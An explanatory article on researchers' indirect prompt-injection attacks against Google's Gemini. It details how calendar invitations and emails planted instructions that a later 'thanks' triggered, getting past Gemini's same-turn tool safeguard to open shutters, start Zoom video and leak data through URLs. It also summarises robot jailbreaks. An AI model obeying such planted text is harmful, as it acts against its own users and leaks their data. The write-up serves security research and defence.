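# What Or Yair and colleagues made Google's Gemini do: smart-home control, Zoom calls and data leaks from a calendar invitation

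## How a calendar invitation became a delayed command

Gemini is Google's AI assistant, which can read its user's email and calendar and operate devices in the home. In 2025 three security researchers staged an attack on it in a Tel Aviv apartment. The lights went out, the shutters over four windows rolled up together and the boiler came on, though nobody there had asked for any of it. WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) reported that the commands had arrived in the titles of Google Calendar invitations.

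The three were Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen, a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa, and Or Yair, who leads a research team at the security firm SafeBreach. They presented the work in August 2025 at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences in Las Vegas. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) sets out fourteen attack scenarios, which range from abusive messages to Zoom calls and leaked email, though the DEF CON talk abstract of the same title (2025) counts fifteen. In most of the scenarios, the attacker plants an instruction that does nothing until the user makes some ordinary reply, such as "thanks".

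### The assistant and its parts

The Gemini assistant is available as a website, as a phone app and inside Google Assistant, the voice assistant on Android devices. In each case the user talks to a single large language model, the orchestrator, which at the time of the tests was a model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro. The orchestrator breaks a request into tasks and passes each one to an agent, a component that handles one service, such as Gmail, Calendar, Drive or Google Home. An agent acts by calling functions, known as tools. The Calendar agent, for instance, has one tool for listing events and another for deleting them. The available tools depend on the device, and the Android version may have more of them than the iPhone or web versions.

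Nassi and colleagues report that each agent's working material is hidden from the other agents, and that the orchestrator receives only the agent's output. That output is added to the orchestrator's context, which is all the text the model has in a conversation: the user's messages, its own replies and whatever the agents have returned. So when a user asks what is on this week, the event titles, which other people may have written, enter the same context as the user's own words.

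Language models are bad at distinguishing material to report on from instructions to carry out, because both arrive in one run of text with nothing that reliably separates them. Indirect prompt injection, which Kai Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, exploits this weakness. The attacker hides instructions in third-party content, and the model treats them as if they came from its user. In the Gemini demonstrations, the researchers planted event titles that imitated the end of the calendar listing and then addressed the assistant as though the user had given it a new role.

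The researchers use a broader term, promptware, for prompts built to behave like malware. On their project website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair describe promptware as the threat and indirect prompt injection as one way of delivering it. An attacker can also deliver promptware directly, by typing it into a chatbot to target the company that runs it. The researchers call the Gemini attacks targeted promptware because the sender picks the victim and the outcome in advance. They contrast this with the Mirai botnet, malware that found its own targets as it spread.

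The attacker needs only the victim's email address and a way to share something Gemini will later read, which can be a calendar invitation, an email or a Google Docs file. According to the paper, an ordinary laptop is enough and preparation takes less than a day. The attacker doesn't need graphics processors or access to the model's internals. Cohen told WIRED that the planted texts were "plain English", and the researchers said that pretty much anyone could write one, though their scoring in the paper assumes someone with the computing skills of a bachelor's graduate.

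Nassi, Cohen and Yair ran every experiment on their own Gemini accounts so that any damage would affect only them, and they recorded the results on video. The attacks therefore worked against Google's live product, whereas much academic work on attacking AI systems has not been tested that way. The paper gives no success rate. Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management for Google Workspace, told WIRED that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws.

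### Why the command had to wait

In the obvious version of the attack, Gemini would read the planted title and open the window immediately. Google had at least partly anticipated this.

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had run into the safeguard in November 2023, when the assistant was still called Bard. He described it the following February in *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Rehberger gave the assistant content with hidden instructions to see which tools they could trigger. Tools for looking up flights, hotels and YouTube videos ran immediately, but the tool for accessing the user's own email and documents, which Google called the Workspace Extension, did not. He concluded that once untrusted content had entered the conversation, Gemini would not call its sensitive tools in the same turn. A turn is one message from the user and everything the assistant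 does in response.

The restriction lasted only until the end of the turn. Rehberger sent himself an email containing a hidden instruction for Gemini to find a document about cats in his Drive and print it out the next time the user made a request. He asked Gemini to retrieve the email, and nothing unusual happened. When he made another request, Gemini called the Workspace Extension and brought the document into the chat. This technique is called delayed tool invocation: an attacker plants an instruction that triggers a tool call only in a later turn, when the user says something ordinary.

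The damage was small at the time because the document appeared only in the user's own chat, and Google had already closed one route an attacker could have used to extract it. Rehberger reported the behaviour to Google, which confirmed it was tracking the issue. He also warned in Embrace The Red that the impact would be high if Gemini ever gained tools that could write or change things. By early 2025 Gemini had tools that could delete calendar events, switch home devices on and off, and open links on a phone.

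Nassi, Cohen and Yair describe another limit. Only the orchestrator can launch an agent, so the Calendar agent cannot start the Google Home agent, even if a planted title tells it to. This rule exists to stop one compromised agent from setting off a chain of others, and each agent's working material is private for the same reason. The launch rule and the one Rehberger found may be the same safeguard described in two ways, since neither he nor the later team could see inside Google's system.

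Delaying the command gets past both rules. A rule that holds back sensitive tools during the turn in which outside text arrives doesn't apply to the next turn, when the same text is just part of the conversation so far. The rule about launching agents is never broken, because the Calendar agent only returns its output, as it should, and that output includes the planted title. The orchestrator reads the title, keeps it in context and later calls the Home agent itself, which it is allowed to do. The isolation between agents fails because it has to let the Calendar agent's output through. Witts (2025), in *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*, a report from the Black Hat talk, also credits delayed invocation with getting round the restriction on chaining agents.

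### One conversation, turn by turn

In the attack that opened the windows, the attacker first sends the victim a meeting invitation with the instruction in its title. If the victim's calendar accepts invitations automatically, the event appears among the others, where the victim either sees it as another meeting or overlooks it. The model has no input yet because no conversation is under way, and the title can sit on the calendar for days.

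At some point the victim asks Gemini what is on this week. The orchestrator identifies this as a calendar request and calls the Calendar agent, which uses its tool for listing events and returns their titles, including the planted one.

The victim then sees what looks like a normal answer. An attacker can keep the odd title out of view. According to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, which relays SafeBreach's account, the display shows only five events, so an attacker who sends several invitations can push the harmful one into sixth place, behind a "Show more" button. Gemini still reads all six. Its context now holds the user's question and the list of events, which includes instructions to act as a controller of the home, wait, and open the window when the user types one of a few polite words. Gemini calls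 no further tool in this turn, so a safeguard that checks only this turn has nothing to block.

The victim types "thanks" to end the conversation, but the message also meets the condition set one turn earlier. It is a genuine message from the account's owner and the most recent one in the context. The orchestrator then calls the Google Home agent, which runs its tool and opens the window.

The researchers varied the trigger. In the windows attack, it was a short list of polite phrases. In an attack that deleted calendar events, almost any English word worked. WIRED describes a version in which Gemini asked whether it could help with anything else, and answering "no" started a Zoom call. Polite phrases are still a clever choice, because people tend to say them just after the assistant has read out their calendar and don't think of them as permission for anything.

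If the victim says nothing more, the instruction stays idle and lapses when the session ends, which is why Nassi, Cohen and Yair call this short-term context poisoning. The event remains on the calendar, though, and a later question about the same week would bring its title back into context.

### How much the victim has to do

Security researchers grade attacks by how many clicks they require from the victim. A one-click attack requires an action, typically opening a link, while a zero-click attack requires none. Nassi and colleagues call theirs a "1/2-click" attack. The victim has to ask Gemini about meetings or emails, but the researchers argue that the average user checks both several times a day, so the attacker can count on it happening soon.

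The attack needs someone who asks Gemini about their calendar, and the delayed version also needs a suitable reply. Many people check their calendars in the Calendar app instead, which puts nothing into Gemini's context. The label "half a click" seems fair for people who habitually ask Gemini, but for everyone else the attack may never start. The paper's risk scoring is more cautious than the label. It gives most of the scenarios two points out of three for user interaction and reserves the third point for attacks that need no action from the user.

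Still, the victim does nothing careless. Security experts have warned people for decades not to open strange attachments or follow strange links, and the victim does neither. The attack also doesn't require the victim to accept the invitation.

### The dispute over calendar settings

All of this depends on the invitation getting onto the calendar. Google's Wen told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default settings for who can add invitations to someone's calendar. If so, the demonstrations would have started from an account more open than a typical one. The researchers replied that they had shown some of the fourteen attacks with the planted text in an email subject or a document title instead.

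Google's help page *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes three options for this setting. "From everyone" automatically adds every invitation sent to the user's address to the calendar. The known-senders option automatically adds only invitations from contacts, members of the same organisation and people the user has dealt with before, and the rest arrive as email. The strictest option keeps every event off the calendar until the user has answered the emailed invitation. The help page does not identify the default.

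Other records give a mixed picture. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) introduced the known-senders setting in July 2022 as something users could choose. In February 2023, Android Police reported that the default had been "From everyone" and that, after repeated waves of calendar spam, Google had begun switching some users to known senders only. That would support Wen. But in December 2024, two months before the researchers reported their findings, Google was still advising people to "enable" the setting, in a statement that appears in Check Point's *Google Calendar Notifications Bypassing Email Security Policies*. This suggests that the setting was not already on for everyone.

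An administrator can also set a default for all staff in an organisation, as Google's *Automatically add events to calendars* explains. In *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*, Grossi (2026) told Brown University staff that the default there had been "From everyone" until 2026, when the university changed it because of a rise in calendar phishing. However, *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a guide from the scheduling company Calendly, says that Google Calendar blocks unknown senders by default.

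So there was probably no single default setting in early 2025. Wen may well have been right about the researchers' accounts, and their published reply does not contradict him. But many other accounts would have let a stranger's invitation through without any change to their settings.

The stricter setting stops strangers, but several of the attackers Nassi, Cohen and Yair have in mind are people the victim knows, such as a spouse or boss who wants to find out where the victim is, or a former friend interested in the victim's apartment. The known-senders rule lets their invitations go straight onto the calendar. The paper adds that Google gives users a reason to avoid the stricter setting by warning that it may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. Google's help page does carry that warning.

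The researchers' answer about email holds for some of the attacks. A calendar setting doesn't affect which emails reach an inbox, and the paper reports a Zoom call and a leak of email subjects that both began with a planted email. For the lights, windows and boiler, however, it describes only attacks that began with calendar invitations. The same mechanism should also work through the Gmail agent, whose output reaches the orchestrator in the same way, but the paper reports no such test on the home devices. Wen's objection therefore applies most strongly to the home-device demonstrations, which drew the most attention.

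## Lights, windows and boiler: the smart-home outcomes

In all three home-device demonstrations, the user asked Gemini about his meetings and then thanked it. The Google Home agent responded by opening the windows, switching on the boiler or turning on the lights, depending on which invitation he had received. For the windows and the boiler, "sure" or "great" would also have triggered the action.

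### Windows or shutters

That is the researchers' version, and other accounts differ on what moved. WIRED describes smart shutters rolling up over the living room and kitchen windows. INCIBE's *Smart home hacked using Gemini AI* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, mentions raised blinds. Witts, who reported from the Black Hat talk, wrote that the video showed Gemini closing the windows.

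The way Google Home handles commands may explain some of this. Owners name their own devices, and the sample commands on Google's support page are "open" or "close" followed by the name of a curtain, blind or shutter. The planted text included an instruction for Google Home to open the window. If the owner had named a motorised shutter "window", the shutter would have gone up. This is a guess, but it fits WIRED's description.

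Accounts differ on whether Gemini turned the lights on or off. The paper's pictures show them coming on, but on the project website Nassi, Cohen and Yair list the outcome as turning the light off. WIRED and Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* also describe the lights going off, while INCIBE mentions both. The researchers may well have done both, since the paper's summary table has a single entry for turning lights on or off. We can't tell from the planted text, because the version printed for the lights, in the paper and on the website, is a copy of the one that opens the window, apparently because of an editing mistake. The discrepancy over the lights matters little, but whether the attack opened a window or a shutter affects how dangerous it is.

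The researchers argue that the window attack is a safety risk because a burglar could use it to get in. If the attack only raised the shutters, the burglar would still have to get past the glass. Raising them might help a little where shutters double as a security barrier, but much less than opening a window would. The researchers also argue that the attack threatens privacy, because someone outside could photograph the resident at home without consent. This argument applies equally to shutters, which block the view when they are down.

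A burglar couldn't choose when the command runs, because that depends on the victim. A victim at home would probably notice four shutters moving at once. The attack would be more useful if the victim thanked Gemini on a phone while at work, but the burglar would then need some way of knowing that the window had opened.

### What Gemini could control

The paper's list of possible attackers includes a burglar who opens windows and unlocks doors. The researchers did not demonstrate the unlocking, and Google had put limits on it before they reported their findings in February 2025. Willison (2024) quoted Google's support page for the new smart-home feature in his link blog post *1st November 2024*. According to the page, Gemini could not perform "some actions" on security devices such as gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, and for those it gave the user a link to the Google Home app.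 Willison guessed that security researchers would soon be having "a lot of fun" with the feature.

The limits stayed in place as the feature spread. When it was released more widely, Android Authority reported that Gemini would open the Google Home app automatically for lock and camera functions. An April 2026 copy of Google's support page still lists unlocking a door as an example of something Gemini can't do, and also rules out any action on a security device that needs a PIN. 9to5Google's sample commands for Gemini for Home, a later version of the assistant, do include locking the front door, but that wouldn't help a burglar get in.

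Google's list of devices that Gemini can control covers lights, switches, heating, televisions, vacuum cleaners and window coverings. It does not include windows themselves, although Google says its sample commands cover only some of the common devices. Google appears to have treated window coverings as a matter of comfort, since its example is a user who complains that the sun is too bright. That is reasonable for a curtain but would be a mistake for a motor that opens the window itself, because a burglar could get in through an open ground-floor window.

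The support page also shows that exposure is limited to users who connect Google Home to the Gemini mobile app with a personal account, not a work or school one. The connection doesn't work in the web version. Once connected, Gemini can operate every device the account controls, including any that the user adds later or that someone else shares with them. Google warns that the controls are for convenience only and that people should not rely on them where a failure could cause injury. That warning is about devices that fail to start or stop, whereas a planted instruction makes a working device follow an attacker's commands.

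### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi, Cohen and Yair graded each outcome with a method they adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. The choice fits the goal they state on the project website, which is to change attitudes to language-model security the way a 2015 remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee changed attitudes to connected cars.

The method combines impact with likelihood. For impact, the researchers grade the harm to the victim's finances, daily operations, safety and privacy, each on a scale from negligible to critical. The worst of the four becomes the overall impact. For likelihood, they give six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack, and take the mean. The window attack scored as follows:

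| Factor | The researchers' judgement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | An ordinary laptop | 3 |
| Expertise | A computing graduate | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | The victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation time | Less than a day | 3 |
| User interaction | Something the victim does often | 2 |

The mean of the six scores is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, which counts as "very likely". The researchers graded the financial impact negligible and the operational impact minor, because anyone can close a window again. They graded the safety impact severe, because of the burglar, and the privacy impact critical, because of the photographs. The worst grade sets the overall impact, and a critical impact that is very likely gives a critical risk, the highest rating available.

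The boiler and the lights have the same likelihood score as the window but less impact. Their worst impact grade is moderate, for safety. The financial harm is minor, since a victim who is away might take hours or days to notice that something is on, and the privacy harm is negligible. Both are rated high overall, two steps below the window.

Replacing the windows with shutters doesn't change the window's rating, because the critical grade for privacy is enough on its own even if the burglary argument fails. This is a little odd, since burglary is the more alarming possibility, and Nassi told WIRED that the worry about putting language models into cars and humanoid robots was that some outcomes would be "safety and not privacy". The privacy grade is also open to question, because it equates a leak of the victim's email with a view into someone's living room, which requires a person outside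 with a camera. If privacy were graded lower and only the burglary counted, the window's rating would fall to very high, the same rating the researchers gave leaked meeting titles, which are also severe and very likely.

### Problems with the rating

The likelihood score measures how easy the attack is to attempt, not how often it works, and the researchers report no success rates. Language models can respond differently to the same text, so a video of one success doesn't show whether the attack works nearly every time or took many tries. Rehberger, who discovered the delaying technique, told WIRED that the attacks might take a hacker some effort, though he also thought the work showed how serious the problem was.

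Taking a mean of the scores is also a problem because an easy condition can make up for a hard one. The attack needs the right calendar setting, the right question and reply from the victim, and a suitable device connected to Gemini, and it fails if any of these is missing. Yet if the user-interaction score for the window attack dropped from 2 to 0, the mean would still be 13/6, or about 2.2 out of 3. The calendar setting and the ownership of motorised shutters are not scored.

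The likelihood score barely distinguishes the scenarios, because the researchers rate thirteen of the fourteen as very likely. The exception is phishing, which they rate as likely because the victim has to type in personal details. The differences between the other ratings therefore come almost entirely from the impact grades, which are partly circular. The paper illustrates its definitions of the grades with the same outcomes that the researchers went on to demonstrate, so the fact that those outcomes received the matching grades is no evidence that the grades are right.

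The paper also contains at least one slip. Its text describes the worst harm from both spam and disinformation as minor and both as very likely, yet spam is rated medium and disinformation low. The summary table instead lists the impact of disinformation as negligible, which would explain the lower rating.

The ratings are still useful because they put the outcomes in a sensible order, with the window above the boiler, and make the researchers' assumptions easy to check. But a "critical" rating means that the harm could be grave and that an attempt would take little effort. It doesn't estimate how many homes are at risk.

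### The 73% figure and the number of attacks shown

The most widely repeated result is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but the paper's own list works out to 71%. Of the fourteen outcomes listed, four are critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low, so ten are high or above. No whole number of outcomes out of fourteen comes to 73%.

The 73% figure may come from an earlier count. In the abstract for their DEF CON talk, Nassi and colleagues gave the same percentage alongside fifteen attacks, and eleven out of fifteen is 73%. If so, the researchers dropped or merged one scenario and didn't update the percentage. The difference is too small to affect the argument, but it is a reason not to treat 73% as precise.

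The researchers demonstrated only eleven of the fourteen scenarios. They took the disinformation scenario from Rehberger's earlier work on Gemini's long-term memory and included it for completeness. They argued that phishing was possible because Gemini had shown the user a link the attacker had chosen in their spam demonstration, and that a self-spreading worm was possible because they had leaked email subjects. Eight of the eleven demonstrated scenarios are rated high or above, which is also 73%.

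Google describes the scenarios as "theoretical" in a statement that Nassi and colleagues reproduce on the project website. That description fits phishing and the worm but not the boiler, which the researchers filmed turning on.

### Whether it was the first attack with physical effects

Before the Gemini smart-home attack, at least two groups had hacked generative AI systems with physical consequences, using robots. WIRED reported that the Gemini researchers believed theirs was the first such hack, which is wrong when stated that broadly.

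In *BadRobot*, first posted in July 2024, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used spoken requests to make robot arms controlled by language models act harmfully. They described this as the first successful jailbreak of a real-world robotic system. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. They also found that a model could refuse a request in words and still send the harmful command to the arm.

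Three months later, *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) presented RoboPAIR, a program that automatically writes jailbreaks for robots. One language model drafts a request and the robot's model answers it. A third model scores how harmful the answer is, and a fourth checks whether the robot could run the resulting code. The first model receives the scores and drafts another request, for up to ten rounds.

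The researchers tried RoboPAIR on three systems, including the Unitree Go2, a commercially available robot dog that passed its owner's spoken commands to GPT-3.5. They asked the dog for seven harmful actions, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit, and made five attempts at each. An attempt counted as a success only if the dog physically carried out the action. RoboPAIR's prompts succeeded in all 35 attempts, while plain requests succeeded in three. The Gemini paper has no comparable figures for the window, the boiler or the lights.

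Nassi, Cohen and Yair define promptware to include malicious prompts that the user types in directly. By that definition, the earlier attack on the robot dog was promptware with physical effects, and they can't dismiss it on the grounds that talking a robot into misbehaving isn't really a hack.

Unlike the robot attacks, the Gemini attacks don't require access to the device or its app, because the owner unknowingly triggers the command. Zhang and colleagues and Robey and colleagues gave their instructions directly to the robots, so an attacker would need access to the robot or its app. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate kinds of attack.

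This may still be the first public demonstration in which text planted by an outsider made a widely used consumer assistant operate devices in a home. The claim has to be limited to consumer assistants and homes because the survey also covers prompt injection against robots.

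## Web pages, Zoom calls and leaked data: the outcomes on the phone

On Android phones, Gemini has a Utilities agent that operates the phone. Google's help page *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* lists what users can ask the agent to do, including setting alarms, taking photos and opening apps and websites. Nassi, Cohen and Yair used the agent's ability to open links to locate a phone, start a download, stream video from the camera and leak private text.

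### From Gemini to other apps

In the attack that deleted calendar events, the Calendar agent returned the planted title to the web version of Gemini, and the victim's next message made the same agent delete a random upcoming event. Nassi and colleagues also added events this way. They call this tool misuse because the agent that reads the planted text then misuses its own tools. The damage is limited to what that agent can do, so a Calendar agent can make someone miss a meeting but can't turn on a camera.

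The phone attacks had no such limit, because a link can open another app. When the victim thanked Gemini, the orchestrator called the Utilities agent, which passed a link to Android. Android opened it in the app that handles that type of link, such as the browser for an ordinary web address or Zoom for a Zoom meeting. That app then ran with the permissions the victim had already given it, so Gemini needed only the ability to open a link, not permission to stream video.

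Nassi and colleagues call this on-device lateral movement, after the security term for an intruder moving from one part of a system to another. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), Yair's account of his follow-up research, describes it as crossing the boundary from Gemini into other apps. It also reports that when the team ran the first attacks, Gemini did not yet check links against Google's database of unsafe sites.

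The researchers say that launching apps worked only on Android because it relies on the operating system's permissions. Nassi and colleagues wrote in the abstract for a talk at CODE BLUE, a security conference, that Gemini's agents had "OS-level Android permissions". A simpler reason, according to Google's help page, is that Utilities exists only in the Android app. On other devices, an attacker could still try to make Gemini display a link, as in the researchers' spam demonstration, but the victim would have to tap it.

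Many Android users would have had Utilities without choosing it. According to an early version of the help page, it was on by default for anyone with Gemini Apps Activity, the setting that keeps a history of their conversations, turned on. But Google was still releasing it gradually, and it worked only with English prompts. According to the same page, Gemini can't find and open specific pages on a website, but this didn't stop the researchers, who supplied the full address. In the May 2026 version of the page, Google still lists opening websites and apps among the agent's functions, and says that users can disconnect Utilities in the settings.

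### The ratings

As with the home devices, the impact grades account for the differences in risk:

| Outcome | What the researchers showed | Impact | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a calendar event | One event deleted at random | Minor | Medium |
| Downloading a file | The start of a download | Minor | Medium |
| Locating the user | A rough location | Moderate | High |
| Leaking meetings | Six meeting titles | Severe | Very high |
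| Leaking emails | One subject line | Critical | Critical |
| Streaming video | A Zoom call in the attacker's meeting room | Critical | Critical |
| Spreading a worm | Nothing, as they did not run it | Critical | Critical |

They rated the deletion of a calendar event as minor because the victim can easily restore it, but restoring it helps only if the victim notices in time. Someone could miss a job interview because the event was gone from their calendar.

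### Location and downloads

The researchers made Gemini open a web page on a server they controlled, read the IP address from the phone's request and used it to estimate where the phone was. A server needs this address to send the page back, and commercial databases match IP addresses to approximate places.

A location estimated from an IP address is rough. The paper's grading scale describes a moderate privacy loss as revealing the user's neighbourhood or town. The estimate can be further off if the phone is using mobile data, since an operator may send traffic from a wide area through the same few addresses. A VPN can also throw it off by hiding the phone's address. The estimate might be enough for a boss to learn that an employee who had called in sick was in another city, but not for a burglar to find the right flat. A web page can also request a precise location, but the browser then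 prompts the user for permission, and the researchers don't report trying this.

Opening the page also started downloading a file onto the phone. WIRED's wording, that a file was downloaded "from a smartphone's web browser", could be misread as saying the attacker took a file from the phone. The researchers report only that the download began, not that anyone opened the file or that it ran. Android normally asks the user before installing an app downloaded through the browser, so a malicious app would still need the victim's approval.

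A medium risk rating for the download seems fair given what the researchers showed, but it doesn't follow from their own method. In their summary table, they grade the download's safety impact as moderate and its overall impact as minor, although the overall grade is supposed to be the worst of the four impact grades. Under that rule, the download would be a high risk. They don't explain either grade, so it isn't clear which one is the mistake.

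### The Zoom call

For the video attack, the planted title contained a link to a Zoom meeting that the attacker controlled. After the victim asked Gemini about his meetings and thanked it, the phone opened Zoom, joined the meeting and began streaming his video. The attack also worked with a planted email. The researchers' summary table lists both the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant as targets.

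The attack needs an Android phone with Utilities available and the Zoom app installed. Nassi and colleagues don't report whether Zoom already had permission to use the camera and microphone, although it presumably did, since Android would otherwise have asked the user first. They also don't say whether the user had signed in to Zoom, whether the phone was unlocked or which video settings were active. Zoom lets people join meetings with the camera off or see a preview before they appear on video, so someone who had chosen either option might have joined the attacker's meeting without showing anything.

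The researchers graded the privacy impact critical, the level their scale assigns to recording someone's video or audio in real time. They graded the operational impact minor, because the victim can leave the call. The grades are consistent, but they apply to different victims. A person looking at the phone would see Zoom open and could close it within seconds, so the attacker might get only a brief view of their face. A person who had spoken to the assistant from across the room might take much longer to notice, though the camera might show only the ceiling.

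The victim's reply determines when the call happens, so an attacker who wanted to be sure of catching it would have to keep the meeting open and recording, perhaps for days. One attacker the researchers imagine, an obsessive fan targeting a celebrity, might well do that. Doing it to thousands of people at once would be harder, even though sending thousands of invitations is easy.

### Meeting titles and an email subject

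Opening a link can also send data out. A web address can contain almost any text, and a browser sends that text to the server when it opens the address. If the text includes something private, the server's owner can read it in the log, even if the page doesn't exist.

The researchers' planted text made Gemini build a web address containing the victim's private data. When the victim said "thanks", the Utilities agent opened it in the browser. This sent the data to an outsider without the victim's permission, which is called exfiltration.

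Rehberger's 2024 experiment had not leaked data, because the document never left the chat. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) explain such leaks with three conditions that Willison had set out: the system takes in untrusted text, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside world. Gemini met the first two conditions whenever it read a calendar containing a stranger's invitation. On Android, it also met the third because it could open links.

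The tests leaked little data. In the calendar test, a single request carried the titles of six meetings, which appear to have been made up for the experiment. In the email test, the request carried the subject line of one email. The planted text specified which sender's email to leak, so a real attacker could choose a sender whose emails were likely to be useful.

The test sent out a single email subject line and no message text, but Nassi and colleagues list this outcome on their project website as "exfiltrating a user's emails via the browser". A heading further down the page refers more accurately to email subjects, although the planted text beneath it is the one that leaked the calendar.

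The email leak's rating depends on how the leaked subject line is classified. On the paper's scale, a privacy loss is severe if it exposes important information, such as calendar events, and critical if it exposes sensitive data, such as emails or passwords. The researchers treated the subject line as an email and graded the privacy loss critical. But a subject line, like a meeting title, is a short description that may or may not reveal something private. "Appointment at the oncology clinic" is equally private in either place. If both leaks were graded severe, the email leak's rating would drop one step, from critical to very high.

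The critical grade is reasonable as a judgement about what the flaw might have allowed, but the experiment itself supports a narrower claim. Some services put login codes in subject lines, and an attacker who could read one might get into an account. Any other text in Gemini's context could in principle also go into a web address, and since the Gmail agent helps users read their mail, message text might have leaked in the same way. However, long addresses can fail, and Gemini would have had to copy the text accurately.

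### The worm

Nassi and colleagues argued that the email leak could become a computer worm, malware that spreads from one victim to the next. The planted email would extract the victim's contacts and other data and send them to the attacker's server. Those contacts would then receive emails with the same planted text, and any of them who asked Gemini about their inbox could have their own contacts leaked too.

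The researchers did not build or run this worm. They had shown that an email could make Gemini leak a subject line, but not that it could collect contacts or pass the attack on to a second person. They also did not say whether Gemini or the attacker's server would send the new emails. If the server sent them, shutting it down would stop the worm from spreading.

They had some reason to take the idea seriously, because Nassi and Cohen had already worked on Morris II, a 2024 worm. Brodt and colleagues describe it as automatically copying itself into the outgoing messages of AI email assistants to reach new victims. But Morris II involved a different system, so it doesn't show that Gemini would have spread copies in the same way.

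The worm's likelihood score is hard to defend. The researchers gave it the same score as the leak of a single subject line, even though a worm has to succeed with one victim after another to spread. Each new victim would need an Android phone with Utilities, and would have to ask Gemini about their email and then give a suitable reply. If each victim sent the email to 100 contacts and fewer than one in 100 met these conditions, the average victim would infect less than one other person and the outbreak would eventually die out. The researchers don't estimate that fraction, so the critical rating reflects the harm a worm would do if it worked.

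### Comparing the Zoom attack with malware

Brodt and colleagues analysed thirty-six incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and used the Zoom attack as one of two detailed examples. Nassi is one of the paper's four authors, so this isn't an independent assessment. They adapted the kill chain, a model that security analysts use to break a cyberattack into stages, and applied it to the Zoom attack as follows:

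| Stage | What it means for promptware | The Zoom attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's context | A calendar invitation |
| Privilege escalation | The model goes beyond its normal limits | The text gives Gemini a new role as an opener of links |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out what it can reach | None |
| Persistence | The text survives beyond one session | Possible, if Gemini retrieves the invitation again |
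| Command and control | The attacker can send new instructions | None |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, apps or users | From Gemini to Zoom |
| Action on objective | The attacker achieves the intended harm | Live video of the victim |

The attack covers five of the seven stages, and none of the thirty-six cases covers more. Whether to count the second stage is debatable, though. Brodt and colleagues write that initial access may be enough when the planted text contains a request for something the model would do anyway, and Gemini routinely opens links for its users. The delayed command is a better reason to count the stage, because it got round a safeguard, and their overview of the thirty-six cases lists it under that stage.

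The Zoom attack's persistence is also weak, since it depends on the victim asking about the same week again, and Brodt and colleagues say that reactivation "isn't guaranteed". Their other detailed example, Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT, planted an instruction in the chatbot's long-term memory, which ChatGPT consults in every new conversation. The instruction told ChatGPT to fetch further instructions from a web page, so Rehberger could change what ChatGPT did after the initial attack. The text planted in the Zoom attack could only make Gemini open the meeting link it already contained.

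Brodt and colleagues classify the attack as spyware because its purpose is to watch the victim. It opened a familiar app in full view and lasted only until the victim left the call, whereas people usually think of spyware as something that hides on a device and keeps recording.

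## Google's fixes and the outcomes that returned in 2026

On 22 February 2025, Nassi and colleagues sent Google a detailed report and videos of the attacks through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. They also alerted a few Google employees directly. Google asked for 90 days to develop and release defences, and the two sides met online on 6 March. Counted from the report, the 90 days ended on 23 May. Google sent the researchers a statement for the paper on 26 June, and they published in August.

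Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in that statement, but the researchers had filmed most of them on its live product. In the longer version, Google credited the researchers with helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". Google added that its defences had reached all users before the findings became public.

### What each fix covers

Google had already described most of these defences on 13 June, in Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), a blog post that thanks the three researchers by name. Three of the defences correspond closely to the outcomes in the paper:

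| Fix | What it does | Outcomes it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| User confirmation | Gemini asks before it takes a risky action | Home devices, Zoom calls, deleted events |
| Link checks | Gemini removes or refuses links that look unsafe | Web pages, downloads, location, leaks through a web address |
| Classifiers | Separate models look for planted instructions and filter them out | All of them, including spam and abusive messages |

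User confirmation addresses the original trick directly. A user's "thanks" could trigger Gemini to open a window, so an explicit question about the window should expose the attack. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it has found and waits for approval. "Sometimes there's just certain things that should not be fully automated," Wen told WIRED. But confirmation only works if people understand what they are approving, and few would put up with a question every time they wanted a light on.

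Google relies on Safe Browsing, its database of unsafe sites, to screen links. A list of known bad sites offers little protection against an attacker's new page, but SafeBreach later found that Gemini also refused sites it didn't recognise.

The classifiers address the widest range of attacks because they act on the planted text before Gemini answers. If they find malicious instructions in one of several emails, they can remove that email and let Gemini use the rest. Checking the text matters for spam and abusive messages, which need no tool and so don't trigger a confirmation. In June 2025, Google was still rolling the classifiers out. Google also surrounds outside content with reminders telling the model to focus on the user's task, and it notifies users when it has blocked something.

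Google tested the fixes by rerunning the researchers' attacks along with many variations. It reported that the defences held but gave no figures. Nassi and colleagues note that the defences described in Google's June post either were not deployed during their experiments or did not work.

### The researchers' estimate of the remaining risk

Nassi and colleagues proposed five defences of their own and estimated how much risk would remain if a company used them together. The most direct would stop the assistant from launching an agent after reading outside content unless the user confirmed. Another would process a request with and without the outside content and consult the user when the results differed. A set of fixed rules would look for offensive language and attempts to call an agent.

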